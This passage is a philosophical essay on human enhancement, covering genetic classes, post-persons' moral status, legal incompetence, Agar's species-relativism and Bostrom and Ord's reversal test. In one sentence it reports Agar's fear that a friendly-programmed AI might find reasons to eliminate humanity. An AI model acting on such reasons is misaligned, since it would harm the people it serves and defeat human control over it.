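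Fukuyama does not expect machines to make human work obsolete. He told Walker that human desires have no limit, so people will always find more to do, and that a universal basic income would never succeed because people get their dignity from work. He may well be right about dignity. Unlimited desires mean there will always be more to produce, but machines might produce it.

By the summer of 2026 Fukuyama was also worried about people becoming dependent on AI. He told Yascha Mounk that it could produce a generation who cannot do anything without it, much as many young people who grew up with satellite navigation cannot read a map. Prospect, which interviewed him about his memoir *In the Realm of the Last Man*, describes his fear that a cascade of failures will overwhelm people who no longer understand their own technology. He builds his own computers and robots partly for this reason. Such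 skills would be valuable if machines failed, but much less helpful if the danger came from machines being too capable.

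## Whether enhanced people would rule over the unenhanced

Fukuyama borrowed Jefferson's image of a few people born to ride and the rest born to carry them. Applied to enhancement, this image combines three claims: that enhanced people would have more power than everyone else, that they would abuse it, and that they would be morally entitled to priority. Each could be true without the others. Enhanced people might have power without abusing it, as a kind aristocracy would, or abuse it without being entitled to priority, as a tyrant does. They might also be entitled to priority but be too few or too gentle to insist on it.

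### Genetic classes

In *Remaking Eden* (1997), the American molecular biologist Lee Silver imagined the United States in 2350. A tenth of the population, the "GenRich", carry synthetic genes that their families have added to over generations, and they control the economy, the media and research. The "Naturals" do low-paid service jobs and manual work. Times Higher Education's *It's not the meek who will inherit* describes mixed couples who cannot have children because the two classes' genes have become incompatible. Silver's imaginary scientists expect the classes to become separate species by the end of the third millennium.

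This is roughly what Joy meant by "separate and unequal species". Silver thought nobody could stop it. *Protecting the Endangered Human* (Annas, Andrews and Isasi, 2002) summarises his reasoning that parents who now pay for early education will also pay for early genetic enhancement, and that the market will supply it. But marriages between the classes would spread the new genes, so the classes could separate only if such marriages stayed rare for centuries. A government could also make enhancement free.

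Making enhancements available to everyone might not prevent a class divide. In *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, Bognar (2025) imagines a democracy where enhancements are safe, affordable and available to all, but where many people distrust the government, companies and scientists. Many refuse enhancement, as many refused Covid-19 vaccines, and those who accept tend to be better educated already. Their descendants are healthier and cleverer and cooperate more with one another. The descendants of those who refused gradually lose the competition for good jobs, and two classes form although nobody has oppressed anyone.

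Bognar's story is more believable than Silver's in the short run, though people might stop refusing enhancements as they watched their neighbours' enhanced children thrive. Many people found IVF alarming in 1978, and it is now routine. But that change would come too late for children already born without the enhancements, who would not have made the choice themselves.

### From unequal power to killing

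Annas and colleagues, three specialists in health law, argue that unequal power would lead to atrocities. They expect scientists who clone people to then try to improve them. If this succeeds, the improved people will probably regard ordinary humans as inferior and fit for slavery or slaughter. Ordinary humans may foresee this and kill the improved people first. Annas and colleagues therefore describe species-altering experiments as potential weapons of mass destruction.

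Pre-emptive attack is the more interesting half of the argument because it does not require enhanced people to be wicked. Two peaceful groups may fight if each believes that the other might attack and that whoever strikes first will survive. But the first enhanced people would be the children of unenhanced parents, with unenhanced cousins and schoolfriends, although these ties would be weaker after Silver's thousand years. Differences between groups also do not usually lead to war. The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin pointed out in 1996 that neighbouring ethnic groups in Africa and the former Soviet Union had mostly lived in peace. Annas and colleagues claim more than anyone knows when they call the potential for genocide "predictable".

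As a remedy, Annas and colleagues proposed a treaty called the Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species. It would require governments to prohibit anyone from starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with an embryo, egg or sperm that someone had intentionally altered in a heritable way. Governments would also have to regulate fertility clinics, and countries that joined could not exempt themselves from particular articles. Annas and colleagues wanted both prohibited acts to become international crimes. They argued that a ban would rightly place the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to alter the species, because that person would first have to persuade the world to change the law.

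The treaty is too broad and too narrow for its purpose. It would forbid parents to correct a gene for a fatal disease, even though doing so threatens nobody. Yet it would allow them to choose among unaltered embryos, so genetic classes could still form, if more slowly, and it does not cover drugs or brain implants. Annas and colleagues also cite an objection from Gregory Stock, a supporter of genetic enhancement, that every country would have an economic incentive to break the treaty and capture the market.

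No government has adopted it. France and Germany proposed a treaty that would ban only human cloning, and in November 2003 a United Nations committee voted 80 to 79 to suspend work on the treaty, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). But the *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) counts more than 50 countries whose own laws or regulations restrict heritable modification, including 29 that have ratified a binding European convention. China jailed He Jiankui, who had edited the twins' embryos, only after the girls were born.

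### Thresholds and scales of moral status

Even if enhanced people never mistreated anyone, a higher moral status might entitle them to more than other people. Whether they could have a higher status depends on whether moral status is a scale, like wealth, or a threshold, like a driving test, where a superb driver gets the same licence as one who barely passed.

Allen Buchanan, who doubts that altering human nature is wrong in itself, thinks personhood is a threshold. On his view, a person is a being who can act for reasons, answer for what she does and hold others to account. People differ greatly in how well they do this, but everyone who can do it at all has the same moral status. An enhanced woman who reasoned far better than her neighbours would therefore be a more capable person, but her status would be no higher than theirs. Buchanan does not claim to have proved that a higher status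 is impossible, but he says nobody has explained what would qualify someone for one.

Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, replies that there can be several thresholds on one scale. He borrows the philosopher Thomas Douglas's distinction between strong and weak thresholds. Improvements above a strong threshold make no difference to status. Moderate improvements above a weak threshold make no difference either, but very large ones might. A language school, for example, puts students with quite different levels of Spanish in the same intermediate class, yet still has an advanced class above it. All living people fall within a fairly narrow band of ability, so their equality is consistent with personhood being either kind of threshold.

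Agar then argues that a moral status higher than that of persons probably exists. Rocks have no moral status, sheep have some, and persons have more. Practical reasoning could improve without limit, so it would be surprising if no status were higher than ours. We cannot describe that status because understanding the reasoning that qualified a being for it would mean being able to do that reasoning, just as someone who really understands a proof can produce its main steps. Agar thinks we should therefore defer to sincere beings who are much better at such reasoning, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999 recurring equals 1.

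Three cases are not many, as Agar acknowledges, and a rock, which has no status, adds little. The other two each add a new kind of ability: sheep can suffer, and persons can also give and demand reasons. Nothing in the series suggests that more of the same ability would confer a higher status. The comparison with mathematics is also unfair to the doubter. If *x* is 0.999 recurring, then 10*x* is 9.999 recurring, so 9*x* is 9 and *x* is 1. Mathematicians can show this to a schoolchild, and they gain nothing if she believes it. Enhanced people would be asking us to accept a conclusion that favoured them, based on an argument we could not follow. Their sincerity would not be a good enough reason to accept it, since many slaveholders were sincere too.

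A deeper objection is that Agar's argument applies only to theories that base status on mental ability. *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009) discusses the common belief that people with severe cognitive limitations are as inviolable as anyone else. If that belief is right, a human being can lack the abilities that Buchanan requires and still have full status, so it is hard to see why having far more of those abilities should raise a person's status. Agar's argument may therefore be a better reason to doubt such theories than to expect enhanced people to have a higher status.

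### What a higher status would permit

Buchanan thinks persons are inviolable, which seems to leave no higher moral status for enhanced people to have. The philosopher Jeff McMahan answers that inviolability comes in degrees. Most people would accept the deaths of a few workers at a nuclear power plant if nothing else could save a town. If it is permissible to sacrifice one person to save 10,000, it might be permissible to sacrifice a being of higher status, whom Agar calls a "post-person", only to save at least a million.

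Such emergencies are rare, and Agar is more worried about what he calls supreme opportunities. Scientists perform lethal experiments on monkeys to find treatments for Parkinson's disease, but they may not do this to people, however useful the results would be. One explanation is that people can reason, which they could still do after post-persons appeared. Agar prefers the explanation that no other being ranks above people, which would then stop being true. He prefers it because every known gap in status seems to permit such sacrifices, as when people feed carrots to rabbits or experiment on monkeys. Unenhanced people might make ideal experimental subjects because they would be so closely related to the post-persons being treated. They would also be last in line for the treatment, as a monkey with Parkinson's would be today.

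In Agar's scenario, the wrongdoers are those who create the post-persons, not the post-persons themselves. Nobody has a duty to create beings whose needs would take precedence over everyone else's, so people can avoid the problem by not creating them.

His choice between the explanations is doubtful. A woman, unlike a monkey, can understand an experiment and refuse to take part, and her refusal seems to be a large part of what makes it wrong to go ahead. If this ability to refuse is what protects people, they would still be protected if a cleverer being arrived.

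Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, accepts that post-persons are possible but disputes the argument on different grounds. Monkeys are probably worse off because people exist, but people often mistreat monkeys, whereas Agar assumes that post-persons would never mistreat us. The right comparison is with a world where people treated animals only as morality allows, which might require compensating them so fully that they would be no worse off. Someone who died in post-persons' research could not be compensated, but everyone could still expect to gain overall from the research. If it raised each unenhanced person's yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000, and the resulting medicines lowered that risk by 1 in 1,000, each would be a hundred times more likely to be saved by the medicines than killed by the research. This assumes that post-persons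 would share the medicines, which Agar doubts.

Douglas also thinks the harm could be worth it. He imagines a world with all the present animals but no people, where a godlike observer can create people but knows that the animals will suffer as a result. It isn't clear that creating people would be wrong, because many of them would have rich lives, and the same might be true of post-persons. *Is Agar biased against ‘post-persons’?* (2013) makes the related complaint that Agar's argument is biased in favour of ordinary persons. Agar could answer that existing people have a claim not to be harmed, while nobody has a claim to be created. But that answer is weaker if existing people become post-persons themselves, since they would benefit. In *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, Douglas (2013) adds that enhancement need not worsen the overall distribution of immunity to harm,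 even if unenhanced people become less immune, which may be true but would do little to reassure them.

Agar's case involves machines mainly in *Humanity's End*. Bronstein describes Agar's fear that even an artificial intelligence programmed to be friendly might see good reasons to eliminate humanity. A machine could act on such reasons whether or not they were good. Anyone claiming that it was entitled to do so would also have to show that it had moral status, which people who agree with Searle about machine consciousness may well deny.

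### Failing a test without changing

Unenhanced people might lose their rights even if nobody abused them or outranked them. The philosopher Daniel Wikler argues this in a chapter that *Future Incompetence* (Hanson, 2009) quotes at length. Wikler observes that some people with mild or moderate intellectual disabilities seem slow only after they move from certain farms to the city. The majority has arranged the city to suit itself, and people who cannot manage there may lose some of their rights for their own protection. Wikler concludes that an enhanced majority could do the same to everyone else.

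Suppose a man of average intelligence manages his own flat, wages and medical care. Over forty years, an enhanced majority redesigns everyday life for its own convenience. A lease that once took ten pages now has 300 interdependent conditions, which an enhanced tenant takes in at a glance. The man signs one and loses his savings through a clause he could not follow. After several such losses, a court asks whether he can understand and weigh the information he needs to run his affairs. He can't, even though his mind works as well as it did when he managed on his own, so the court appoints a guardian, who sincerely wants to help him.

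If nearly everyone were enhanced, most unenhanced people could be classed as incompetent. As a crude stand-in for a legal test, society might treat anyone more than two standard deviations below the average as incompetent. Today that means an IQ below 70, or about 2 per cent of people. If nearly everyone gained 40 points, the cutoff would rise to about 110 on today's IQ scale, and three-quarters of people with today's abilities would fall below it.

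The law does not have to work this way. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, adults are presumed competent and assessed one decision at a time, so a man who cannot manage investments may still decide where to live. A person also counts as understanding information if he can understand an explanation suited to him, such as one in simple language. Under that rule, the tenant would be incompetent only if nobody could explain the lease to him, and enhanced lawyers should be good at explaining it.

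Some decisions might be too complicated to explain to unenhanced people, but they could still consent to them, as patients already consent to surgery they do not understand. A surgeon's greater knowledge does not entitle her to operate without that consent. *Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) similarly argues that classical liberalism allows competent people to restrict the liberty of incompetent people for their own good, but does not allow enhanced people to restrict the liberty of people with normal abilities.

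Wikler's argument still poses a problem for anyone who wants a fixed standard. What a person needs to understand depends on where he lives, and it would be suspicious if the right standard happened to lie just below the people who now set it. Hanson asks paternalists who think their better judgement entitles them to run other people's lives whether they would accept the rule of people with greatly enhanced minds. One consistent answer is that today's majority should take fewer rights away. The UN's 2006 convention on the rights of people with disabilities is consistent with that answer, since it requires governments to recognise disabled people's equal legal capacity and give them the support they need to use it. The enhanced majority would then owe the tenant a simpler lease or a good adviser instead of a guardian.

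### Whether democracy could include both

James Hughes, the sociologist whom Agar criticises, thinks democracies could hold such a society together. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), he argues that rights should belong to persons, whether or not they are human, and that governments should make safe enhancements available to everyone. Bronstein describes the future he expects, in which humans, chimpanzees and posthumans share rights and protections.

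Agar asks how people would come to believe so strongly in common personhood. Chimpanzees have no political rights today, and even animal-rights activists would save a human first in an emergency. This is a fair objection to Hughes's hopes for chimpanzees, but it is a weaker guide to how unenhanced people would be treated, because they could still vote, sue, give evidence and complain in a language that enhanced people understood.

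Powerful groups have sometimes shared power peacefully, but legal rights have not always protected weaker groups. In 1893 New Zealand's all-male parliament gave women the vote without a war, after more than 30,000 women had signed a petition. Americans gave black men the vote after the Civil War, but Southern states later stopped most of them from voting. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered black voters in 1896 and fewer than 1,500 in 1904, although the Constitution still banned denying the vote because of race. Black registration in Mississippi rose from about 7 per cent to about 60 per cent within two years of the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which sent federal officials to enforce the right. The Cherokee won a Supreme Court case in 1832, but the army drove them from their land six years later, and about 4,000 died.

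Legal equality has therefore survived large differences in power, but mainly where the weaker group had allies in the stronger group or a government willing to enforce its rights. Unenhanced people would have such allies at first, including their own enhanced children. But the differences in ability would be real this time, as Fukuyama feared.

Bognar considers whether a liberal state should step in before the differences between enhanced and unenhanced people grow too large. Some egalitarians would say it should. They think equality is mainly about whether citizens can deal with one another without domination, and they expect a wide gap in ability to make this impossible eventually, even if everyone starts with the same rights. But if the state restricts enhancement, it sides with citizens who think altering genes is wrong against those who do not, and if it leaves the choice to individuals,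 it may allow a hierarchy to form. Bognar thinks this leaves liberals at a stalemate.

There may be a middle option, since a state can limit how people use an advantage without limiting the advantage itself. Many democracies let people become very rich but restrict how much they may spend on elections. They could let people enhance themselves but reserve some seats on juries and public bodies for the unenhanced, or require that laws be written so the unenhanced can understand them. Such rules would need votes, and in Silver's America the Naturals would have nine votes in ten. But in the society Wikler imagines, the unenhanced would be a minority, and a court that could appoint a guardian for the tenant might also be able to take away his vote, as courts in many American states can now do to people under guardianship.

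## Whether people have reason to remain human

Nicholas Agar thinks radical enhancement could be bad for the person who receives it, even if everything goes to plan. He would object to it even if it were safe and free, nobody were pressured to accept it, and people who declined it lived as well as before, with no threat to anyone's vote, job or rights.

Take a woman of 35 who has run marathons with the same club for ten years and whose best time is 3 hours 20 minutes. A doctor offers her a treatment that would let her run the whole distance at Usain Bolt's record 100-metre pace, finishing in about 67 minutes. Her brain would stay as it is, so she would not face the risk of death that Agar sees in uploading. Agar would be happy for her to accept a smaller improvement that let her keep up with today's best runners, but he thinks she has good reason to refuse this treatment.

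### Species-relativism

In *Humanity's End*, Agar relies on species-relativism, the view that members of one species may properly value experiences and ways of life that have no value for members of another. Bronstein, who is somewhat sympathetic to this view, observes that chimpanzees take great joy in picking lice out of each other's hair while few people do, and that neither species is mistaken.

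Agar's own summary of the argument skips some steps. The philosopher John Danaher fills them in roughly as follows in *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011), on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions:

1. People should pursue what promotes or honours their values, and should not pursue what does not.
2. Experiences and ways of life that members of one species properly value may lack value for members of another.
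3. Radical enhancement may create beings who are not human.
4. So radical enhancement may create beings whose experiences and ways of life lack value for humans.
5. So people should not pursue radical enhancement.

Agar claims only that human beings should judge the change by human standards. A posthuman might find her life wonderful, and by her own standards she would be right. Agar's claim is easier to defend than the claim that posthuman lives would be worse by every standard, which he could hardly support without knowing what those lives would be like. But Danaher asks why the runner should not adopt a posthuman's point of view if the enhanced life would be good from that point of view. Agar replies that boundaries between species are more likely to matter morally than boundaries between cultures.

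The third premise depends on what a species is. Agar uses a standard biological definition: a population whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders. He thinks radical enhancement would probably stop enhanced people from breeding with unenhanced people. Blackford doubts this because he thinks the barriers would be mostly psychological, and perhaps no greater than those that already separate people of different classes and cultures. The runner could still marry and have children with another member of her club, so she would still be human by Agar's definition, however fast she ran. But if the treatment would spoil something she cared about, it would do so whether or not she belonged to a new species.

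Blackford also doubts that human beings share enough values to settle the matter. People nearly everywhere care about their children and the security of their society, but they differ over much else, and wanting to escape the limits of the human body may be a common human value too. He suggests that Agar appeal instead to values he shares with his readers. The argument would then not depend on the idea of a species. The runner would have to ask whether she would lose things she values by taking the treatment, and whether she would get enough in return.

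Agar tries to avoid that weighing with the precautionary principle, on which even a small chance of a very bad outcome can be reason enough not to act. Danaher, drawing on the philosopher Neil Manson, replies that this principle is only a template until someone specifies how bad the outcome must be, how strong the evidence for it must be, and what people should do about it. Without these details, a cautious person could use it to argue for either side. For example, the treatment might make the runner lose interest in running, but refusing it might deprive her of the best years of her life.

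### What she would lose

In *Truly Human Enhancement*, Agar explains what a radically enhanced person might lose. He borrows the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's distinction between goods that an activity merely causes and goods that are internal to it. A marathon may bring a runner prize money or lower blood pressure, but she could get either in another way. She can get the internal goods only by running. These might include judging her pace over the first ten miles and keeping going when her legs hurt. Danaher explains in *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014) that Agar values human capacities for both kinds of good.

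People who judge enhancement only by its results tend to assume that more of a capacity is never worse, though each addition may help less than the last. Agar calls this the objective ideal and attributes it to Kurzweil and Max More. His own "anthropocentric ideal" also counts internal goods, so the value of enhancing a capacity may rise at first and then fall. In Danaher's example, an extra 100 IQ points might improve someone's life, while an extra 500 might make it worse.

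Suppose the results of the runner's ability are worth 10 to her now and the running itself is worth 50, a total of 60. With a champion's endurance, the results might be worth 20 and the running 60, a total of 80. With the radical treatment, the results might rise to 30 while the running fell to 10, a total of 40. But if her new speed brought results worth 100, the total would be 110, and she should accept the treatment even though running had become dull.

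Agar therefore has to explain why running would become less valuable. He argues that we value activities when we can more or less accurately imagine ourselves doing them, an explanation Danaher discusses in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* (2014). In 2008 Haile Gebrselassie ran the Berlin marathon in 2 hours 3 minutes 59 seconds, prompting debate about whether anyone would soon break two hours. Amateurs could imagine his race because they had run the same distance more slowly. Agar contrasts him with runners whose blood contains "respirocytes", microscopic robots that the nanotechnologist Robert Freitas has proposed for carrying oxygen. These runners could sprint for 15 minutes or more, and might need a 262-mile race to challenge them. Agar expects us to find such a race less exciting, just as chess fans would rather watch people than computers.

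Danaher can imagine sprinting and can imagine running for a very long time, so he sees no reason why he couldn't imagine doing both together. That seems right for a 67-minute marathon, but less clearly so for the 15-minute marathon mentioned in a review of *Truly Human Enhancement*, which would require an average speed of 169 kilometres an hour.

His other, more damaging complaint is that Agar seems to be explaining a quirk of human psychology when he needs to show what is good for people. A feat that bores spectators may still be good for the athlete, and Agar accepts that enhanced people might find their new abilities thrilling.

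The runner could also make running difficult again. At her new pace, a 262-mile race would take about 11 hours. If it exhausted her as much as 26 miles used to, she would again have to judge her pace and keep going when it hurt. But she could not so easily recover the connection with the rest of her running life. Her old best time would look trivial, and she could no longer race her friends. I think this loss is the best case for Agar's view, because these goods depend on her having roughly the same abilities as other people and her earlier self.

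Danaher (2014) points out in *Should we bet on radical enhancement?* that this argument covers only internal goods. Agar needs a separate argument about results, and he holds that people can get the results they want without radical enhancement. The runner can already cover 26 miles in half an hour by car. Machines may similarly do much of science, so that people could benefit from extraordinary discoveries without radically enhancing their own minds. But this argument does not extend to living longer, which a machine cannot do on someone's behalf.

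### Bostrom's opposing case

Bostrom claims that posthuman lives could be very good by values people already hold. This is easiest to accept for long life, since hardly anyone values illness or a failing memory. If the treatment also kept the runner's body as it was at 35 for two centuries, she could race her great-grandchildren, and she could see the appeal of that without new values.

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom adds an argument that shares Agar's starting point. He adopts the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it, given full knowledge of it and the clearest possible thinking about it. On this theory, some posthuman experiences may already be values for the runner, although she cannot yet have them. But she might have to become posthuman to know them fully, and the process might change what she wants. Nobody could then tell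 whether she had discovered a value she always had or acquired a new one.

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) imagine a group of *Australopithecus*, apelike early relatives of humans, debating whether to raise their intelligence to ours. The group could not have foreseen literature, music or humour. This illustrates well how much a creature may be unable to see. It is weaker evidence that *Australopithecus* had reason to want the change, because we count poetry as a benefit by human standards, and Agar could say that these creatures were right to prefer a good day's foraging in familiar company.

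Bostrom and Ord's comparison with children is better, because it involves one individual changing over time. Children's minds change profoundly as they grow up, and nobody thinks this is bad for them. But as Blackford notes, children generally want to become adults, and they can see roughly what adults are like. Agar doubts that anyone can know as much about what posthumans would be like. For example, Bostrom expects posthumans to still enjoy chess, and Agar asks what basis he has for thinking so.

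### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord suspect that much opposition to enhancement comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. They cite a survey in which Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group already had reliable service, and another had cheaper, less reliable service. In the first group, 60.2 per cent preferred their current service and only 5.7 per cent chose the other group's. In the second, 58.3 per cent preferred their current service and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable one.

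They propose a test for status quo bias. If someone thinks that raising a trait would be bad, we ask whether she thinks lowering it would be good. If she thinks that would be bad too, she is claiming that the present level is better than any level near it. Few levels of a trait are likely to be better than all those near them, so she should explain why this one is. If she cannot, we have reason to suspect status quo bias. Suppose the runner says that any more endurance would spoil marathons for her. Unless she would also like to have less, she has to explain why her current endurance, which lets her finish in 3 hours 20 minutes, is the ideal level.

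Bostrom and Ord accept that people can sometimes pass the test. Evolution has probably brought the ratio of heart size to body size close to its best value. Making everyone four inches taller might not be worth the trouble, because doors, clothes and cars are sized for people of the present height. A change might also be too risky, or it might produce better lives without benefiting anyone who already exists. Trade-offs between traits can matter too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* says that biomedical enhancements can be expected to involve such trade-offs because they improve one capacity at a time. An elite marathon runner who gained muscle would have more weight to carry, and one who lost muscle would have less power, so either change could slow her down.

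They argue that none of these answers works for intelligence. Abstract thought is much more useful now than it was on the savanna, for instance, and people can now easily feed a larger brain. They also offer a thought experiment that takes all the drawbacks and risks into account at once. A poison enters the water supply and slightly damages everyone's brain. Doctors have a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage, so people take it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and everyone is about to become cleverer than people were before the accident. It would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this, so it is hard to see why the same gain would have been bad if the water had never been poisoned.

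Agar can accept most of this, because he does not claim that the present level is best. He would gladly see the runner's endurance rise to a champion's. He thinks the best level is often near the top of the human range, and he expects value to fall beyond it because the runner would start to lose the goods of running as human beings run. Bostrom and Ord admit in a footnote that their test is less conclusive about very large changes, because the best level is more likely to lie within a wide range than a narrow one. In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise.

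Another of their footnotes raises a harder problem for Agar. It describes a series of poisonings, each followed by the therapy and then by recovery. Intelligence ends up far above today's level, and it is difficult to name a step at which people should have refused the therapy or kept the poison. Agar could fairly answer that there may be a best level even if nobody can say exactly where it is, but this will not help the runner much when she has to decide whether to take the next step.

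### Keeping what one already has

The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a different reason for preferring things as they are. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even if something more valuable could replace it. People may value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of their own connection with it. In a passage quoted by Philosophy Etc (2008), Cohen calls conservatism "an expensive taste", because conservatives give up some value to keep the things that have value.

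Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, illustrates this with the Book of Job. God lets Satan destroy Job's family and later gives Job ten more children. However good the new children are, Job still has reason to regret losing the first ones. Nebel applies the principle to the reversal test. Either raising or lowering human intelligence would damage valuable things that exist now, such as present ways of life, so someone who opposes both changes has a reason other than mere bias.

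Bostrom and Ord come close to allowing this. They describe an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar, and about 90 per cent declined to swap. They accept that the students may have become attached to their gifts, which need not be irrational. But they judge enhancement by what would be good overall, so they do not treat such attachments as decisive. Agar asks what is good for a particular person, and that person's attachments are a large part of it.

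The runner can therefore refuse without claiming that her way of running is the best possible. She has given ten years to it, and something better would not be the same thing. It is unclear how strong a reason this is. Nebel thinks other reasons can outweigh it, and Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes Cohen declining to say how much weight it should have. Philosophy Etc questions whether our natural bias towards the people we love should become a principle about everything valuable. That doubt matters less to the runner because she is defending something she loves.

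Cohen's principle also fits Agar's position rather badly. It gives the runner some reason to refuse moderate enhancement, which Agar welcomes, because that would change her running too. Once posthuman ways of life existed, it would give posthumans a reason to preserve them. It has little bearing on what is good for a child not yet conceived, who has no way of life to lose.

### Choosing a change in one's own values

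The runner has good reason to think that the treatment would change what she cares about. Agar calls a change transformative if it alters someone so much that she should afterwards evaluate her experiences, beliefs or achievements quite differently. Suppose that by her present values her life as a club runner is worth 80 and the enhanced life 40. By the values she would have after the treatment, the enhanced life is worth 90 and the old one 30. She will be glad of whichever choice she makes, so she cannot use her later satisfaction to decide between them.

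In *Truly Human Enhancement*, Agar compares such changes to *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, a film in which aliens replace the people of a small town with contented duplicates. The duplicates do not want to change back, but this would not reassure anyone who is still human. The comparison is a little unfair, since the runner, unlike the townspeople, would still be herself. But it does suggest that a reversible treatment would be less of a safeguard than it sounds, because the runner might no longer want to go back.

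Blackford thinks it plausible that people can only choose by their current values, but he points out that those values usually include some openness to change. People become parents, doctors and soldiers knowing that they will come to care about different things, and the runner may once have found running tedious. He doubts that many people place a high value on keeping all their values.

Blackford thinks radical enhancement differs from these familiar choices mainly because nobody has yet gone through it. Someone who wants to be a doctor can watch doctors at work and ask them questions. Blackford borrows the philosopher Agnes Callard's contrast between aspiring to a known role and setting out on an open-ended adventure, as a young American might travel to Europe to find herself. He thinks radical enhancement would at present be a very risky adventure, so he wants people to approach it through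 moderate enhancement, stopping at each stage to take stock.

Small steps would let the runner find out what greater speed was like before she went further. But each step would also change her values a little before she judged it, so she might approve every step towards a life she would have refused at the start. Agar could say the same about the series of poisonings. However, ordinary lives can go this way too. Many people of 60 live in ways that would have dismayed them at 20, and few of them think their younger selves should have had a veto.

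In a draft paper posted on Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), Danaher recasts Agar's worry as an argument from moral risk. Someone who is unsure whether it is wrong to kill animals for food may decide not to eat them, because eating them might be a serious wrong and abstaining would not be. Similarly, the runner knows her present life contains real goods but doesn't know whether the enhanced life would. If she refuses now, she can accept later, but if she accepts now, she may never want to return. This is a good reason to wait before accepting a faster body, but a much weaker reason to refuse a treatment for ageing, since she would die if she waited too long.

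### A refusal, a duty or a ban

Agar's argument supports an individual's refusal of radical transformation. The runner can reasonably say that she would lose things she loves and that she does not trust the satisfaction of the person she would become. But her reason depends on what she values, and another member of her club who had always hated the pain and only wanted to go faster might not share it.

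The argument does not support a duty to refuse. Danaher notes that in *Truly Human Enhancement* Agar asks whether enhancement is good for the person who has it, not whether it is permissible. If the runner accepted and lost more than she gained, she would have made a mistake without wronging anyone. Blackford likewise finds no moral or rational requirement to remain human, though he thinks enhancement should not undermine people's empathy and bonds with one another.

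The conclusion of Danaher's reconstruction covers policies as well as personal choices, but a ban on the treatment would need even more support, because it would overrule the club member who wanted it, for the sake of goods he did not value. A government could more easily justify requiring long trials and a waiting period, since those would help both runners find out what they were choosing. Parents who wanted the treatment for an embryo would be a harder case, because the child would have no present values to consult.

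## Losing cultural and family inheritance

The runner thinks mainly about her own life when she weighs up the treatment, but her parents, her children and her running club might also lose something if she accepted it. People receive much of what they value from others, and someone who changed enough might no longer be able to receive it or pass it on.

A transformed person might lose her genetic tie to her parents and perhaps to her descendants. She and her parents or children might no longer accept each other as family, or understand each other's lives well enough to share them. She might also lose the ability to laugh at a comedy, keep a fast, mourn at a funeral, or otherwise take part in the works, customs and faiths that ordinary human beings made for one another.

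A person can lose any one of these and keep the others. A woman adopted at birth has no genetic link to the parents who raised her, but she may be as close to them as any daughter and sing their hymns. A man whose father disowns him for marrying outside the faith still has his father's genes and can still say his father's prayers. An immigrant's grandson may adore his grandmother and have her eyes, but be unable to read any of the scripture she knows by heart.

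### Kass on lineage

Leon Kass, who chaired the President's Council on Bioethics, made his best-known argument about descent in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), soon after scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep. He observed that nearly every society bases people's identities and duties on descent. People tend to love their own offspring, and customs build on this to make sure someone cares for each child. Kass argued that cloning would confuse these ties. If a woman gave birth to a clone of her husband, she would raise his identical twin, and the child's genetic parents would be her parents-in-law. Kass feared that such a child would not know where he belonged and that the adults would be less sure what they owed him.

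Enhancement by gene editing would not break the line of descent from parents to children. A typical person's genome differs from the standard reference genome in four to five million places. If technicians altered a thousand places in an embryo's genome, any ancestry test would still identify the parents. Only far more extensive editing could threaten descent. Uploading is different because an uploaded person could copy herself but not have children in the ordinary way.

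Families seem to manage even when a child is not descended from both parents. Susan Golombok and colleagues followed British families who had used donated eggs, donated sperm or a surrogate mother. In 2023, when the children were 20, the researchers compared 65 of these families with 52 who had conceived without help, and found no difference in the children's psychological adjustment or in how well mothers and children got on. Relationships tended to be better where parents had told the child how they were conceived before the age of seven. But many donor-conceived people want to know who their donors were, so they evidently care about descent even when their relationships with the parents who raised them do not depend on it. Britain ended anonymity for new donors in 2005.

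Kass also argued, in *L'Chaim and Its Limits* (2001), that people who want to live indefinitely are unwilling to make way for their children. This objection applies to adults who change themselves, and arithmetic gives it some support. In a population of steady size where nearly everyone lives to 80, more than a fifth of people are under 18. If everyone lived to 300, only 6 per cent would be, and many people might go years without speaking to a child. But if people had children at about 30, ten generations of a family could be alive at once, and a girl could learn a song from the ancestor who wrote it. Very long lives might therefore preserve a family's culture better than our own do, though younger members might have to wait a long time before their elders let them change anything.

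### Habermas on designed children

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas was less concerned with who a child's parents were than with what they had decided about her. His argument in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001) runs roughly as follows:

1. To live as a free and equal member of society, a person must be able to see herself as the author of her own life.
2. Parents shape a child by raising her, but she can argue with them and later reject what they taught her.
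3. A child cannot argue with a genetic design, because her parents settled it before she existed, and she cannot undo it.
4. So a designed child might be unable to see herself as the sole author of her life, or as the equal of those who designed her.

Suppose parents choose genes for musical talent, and their daughter hates music. She can give up her lessons, but she will always be someone whose parents designed her to be a musician. Habermas made an exception for preventing serious disease, because parents can reasonably assume the child would agree.

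An obvious reply is that nobody chooses her own genes, and a girl who gets her talent by chance is just as stuck with it as one whose parents selected it. Habermas thought the difference was that no other person had intended the first girl's talent. One woman who discovered at 20 that her parents had selected her musical ear might feel used, while another might not mind, since she could play as well as the day before.

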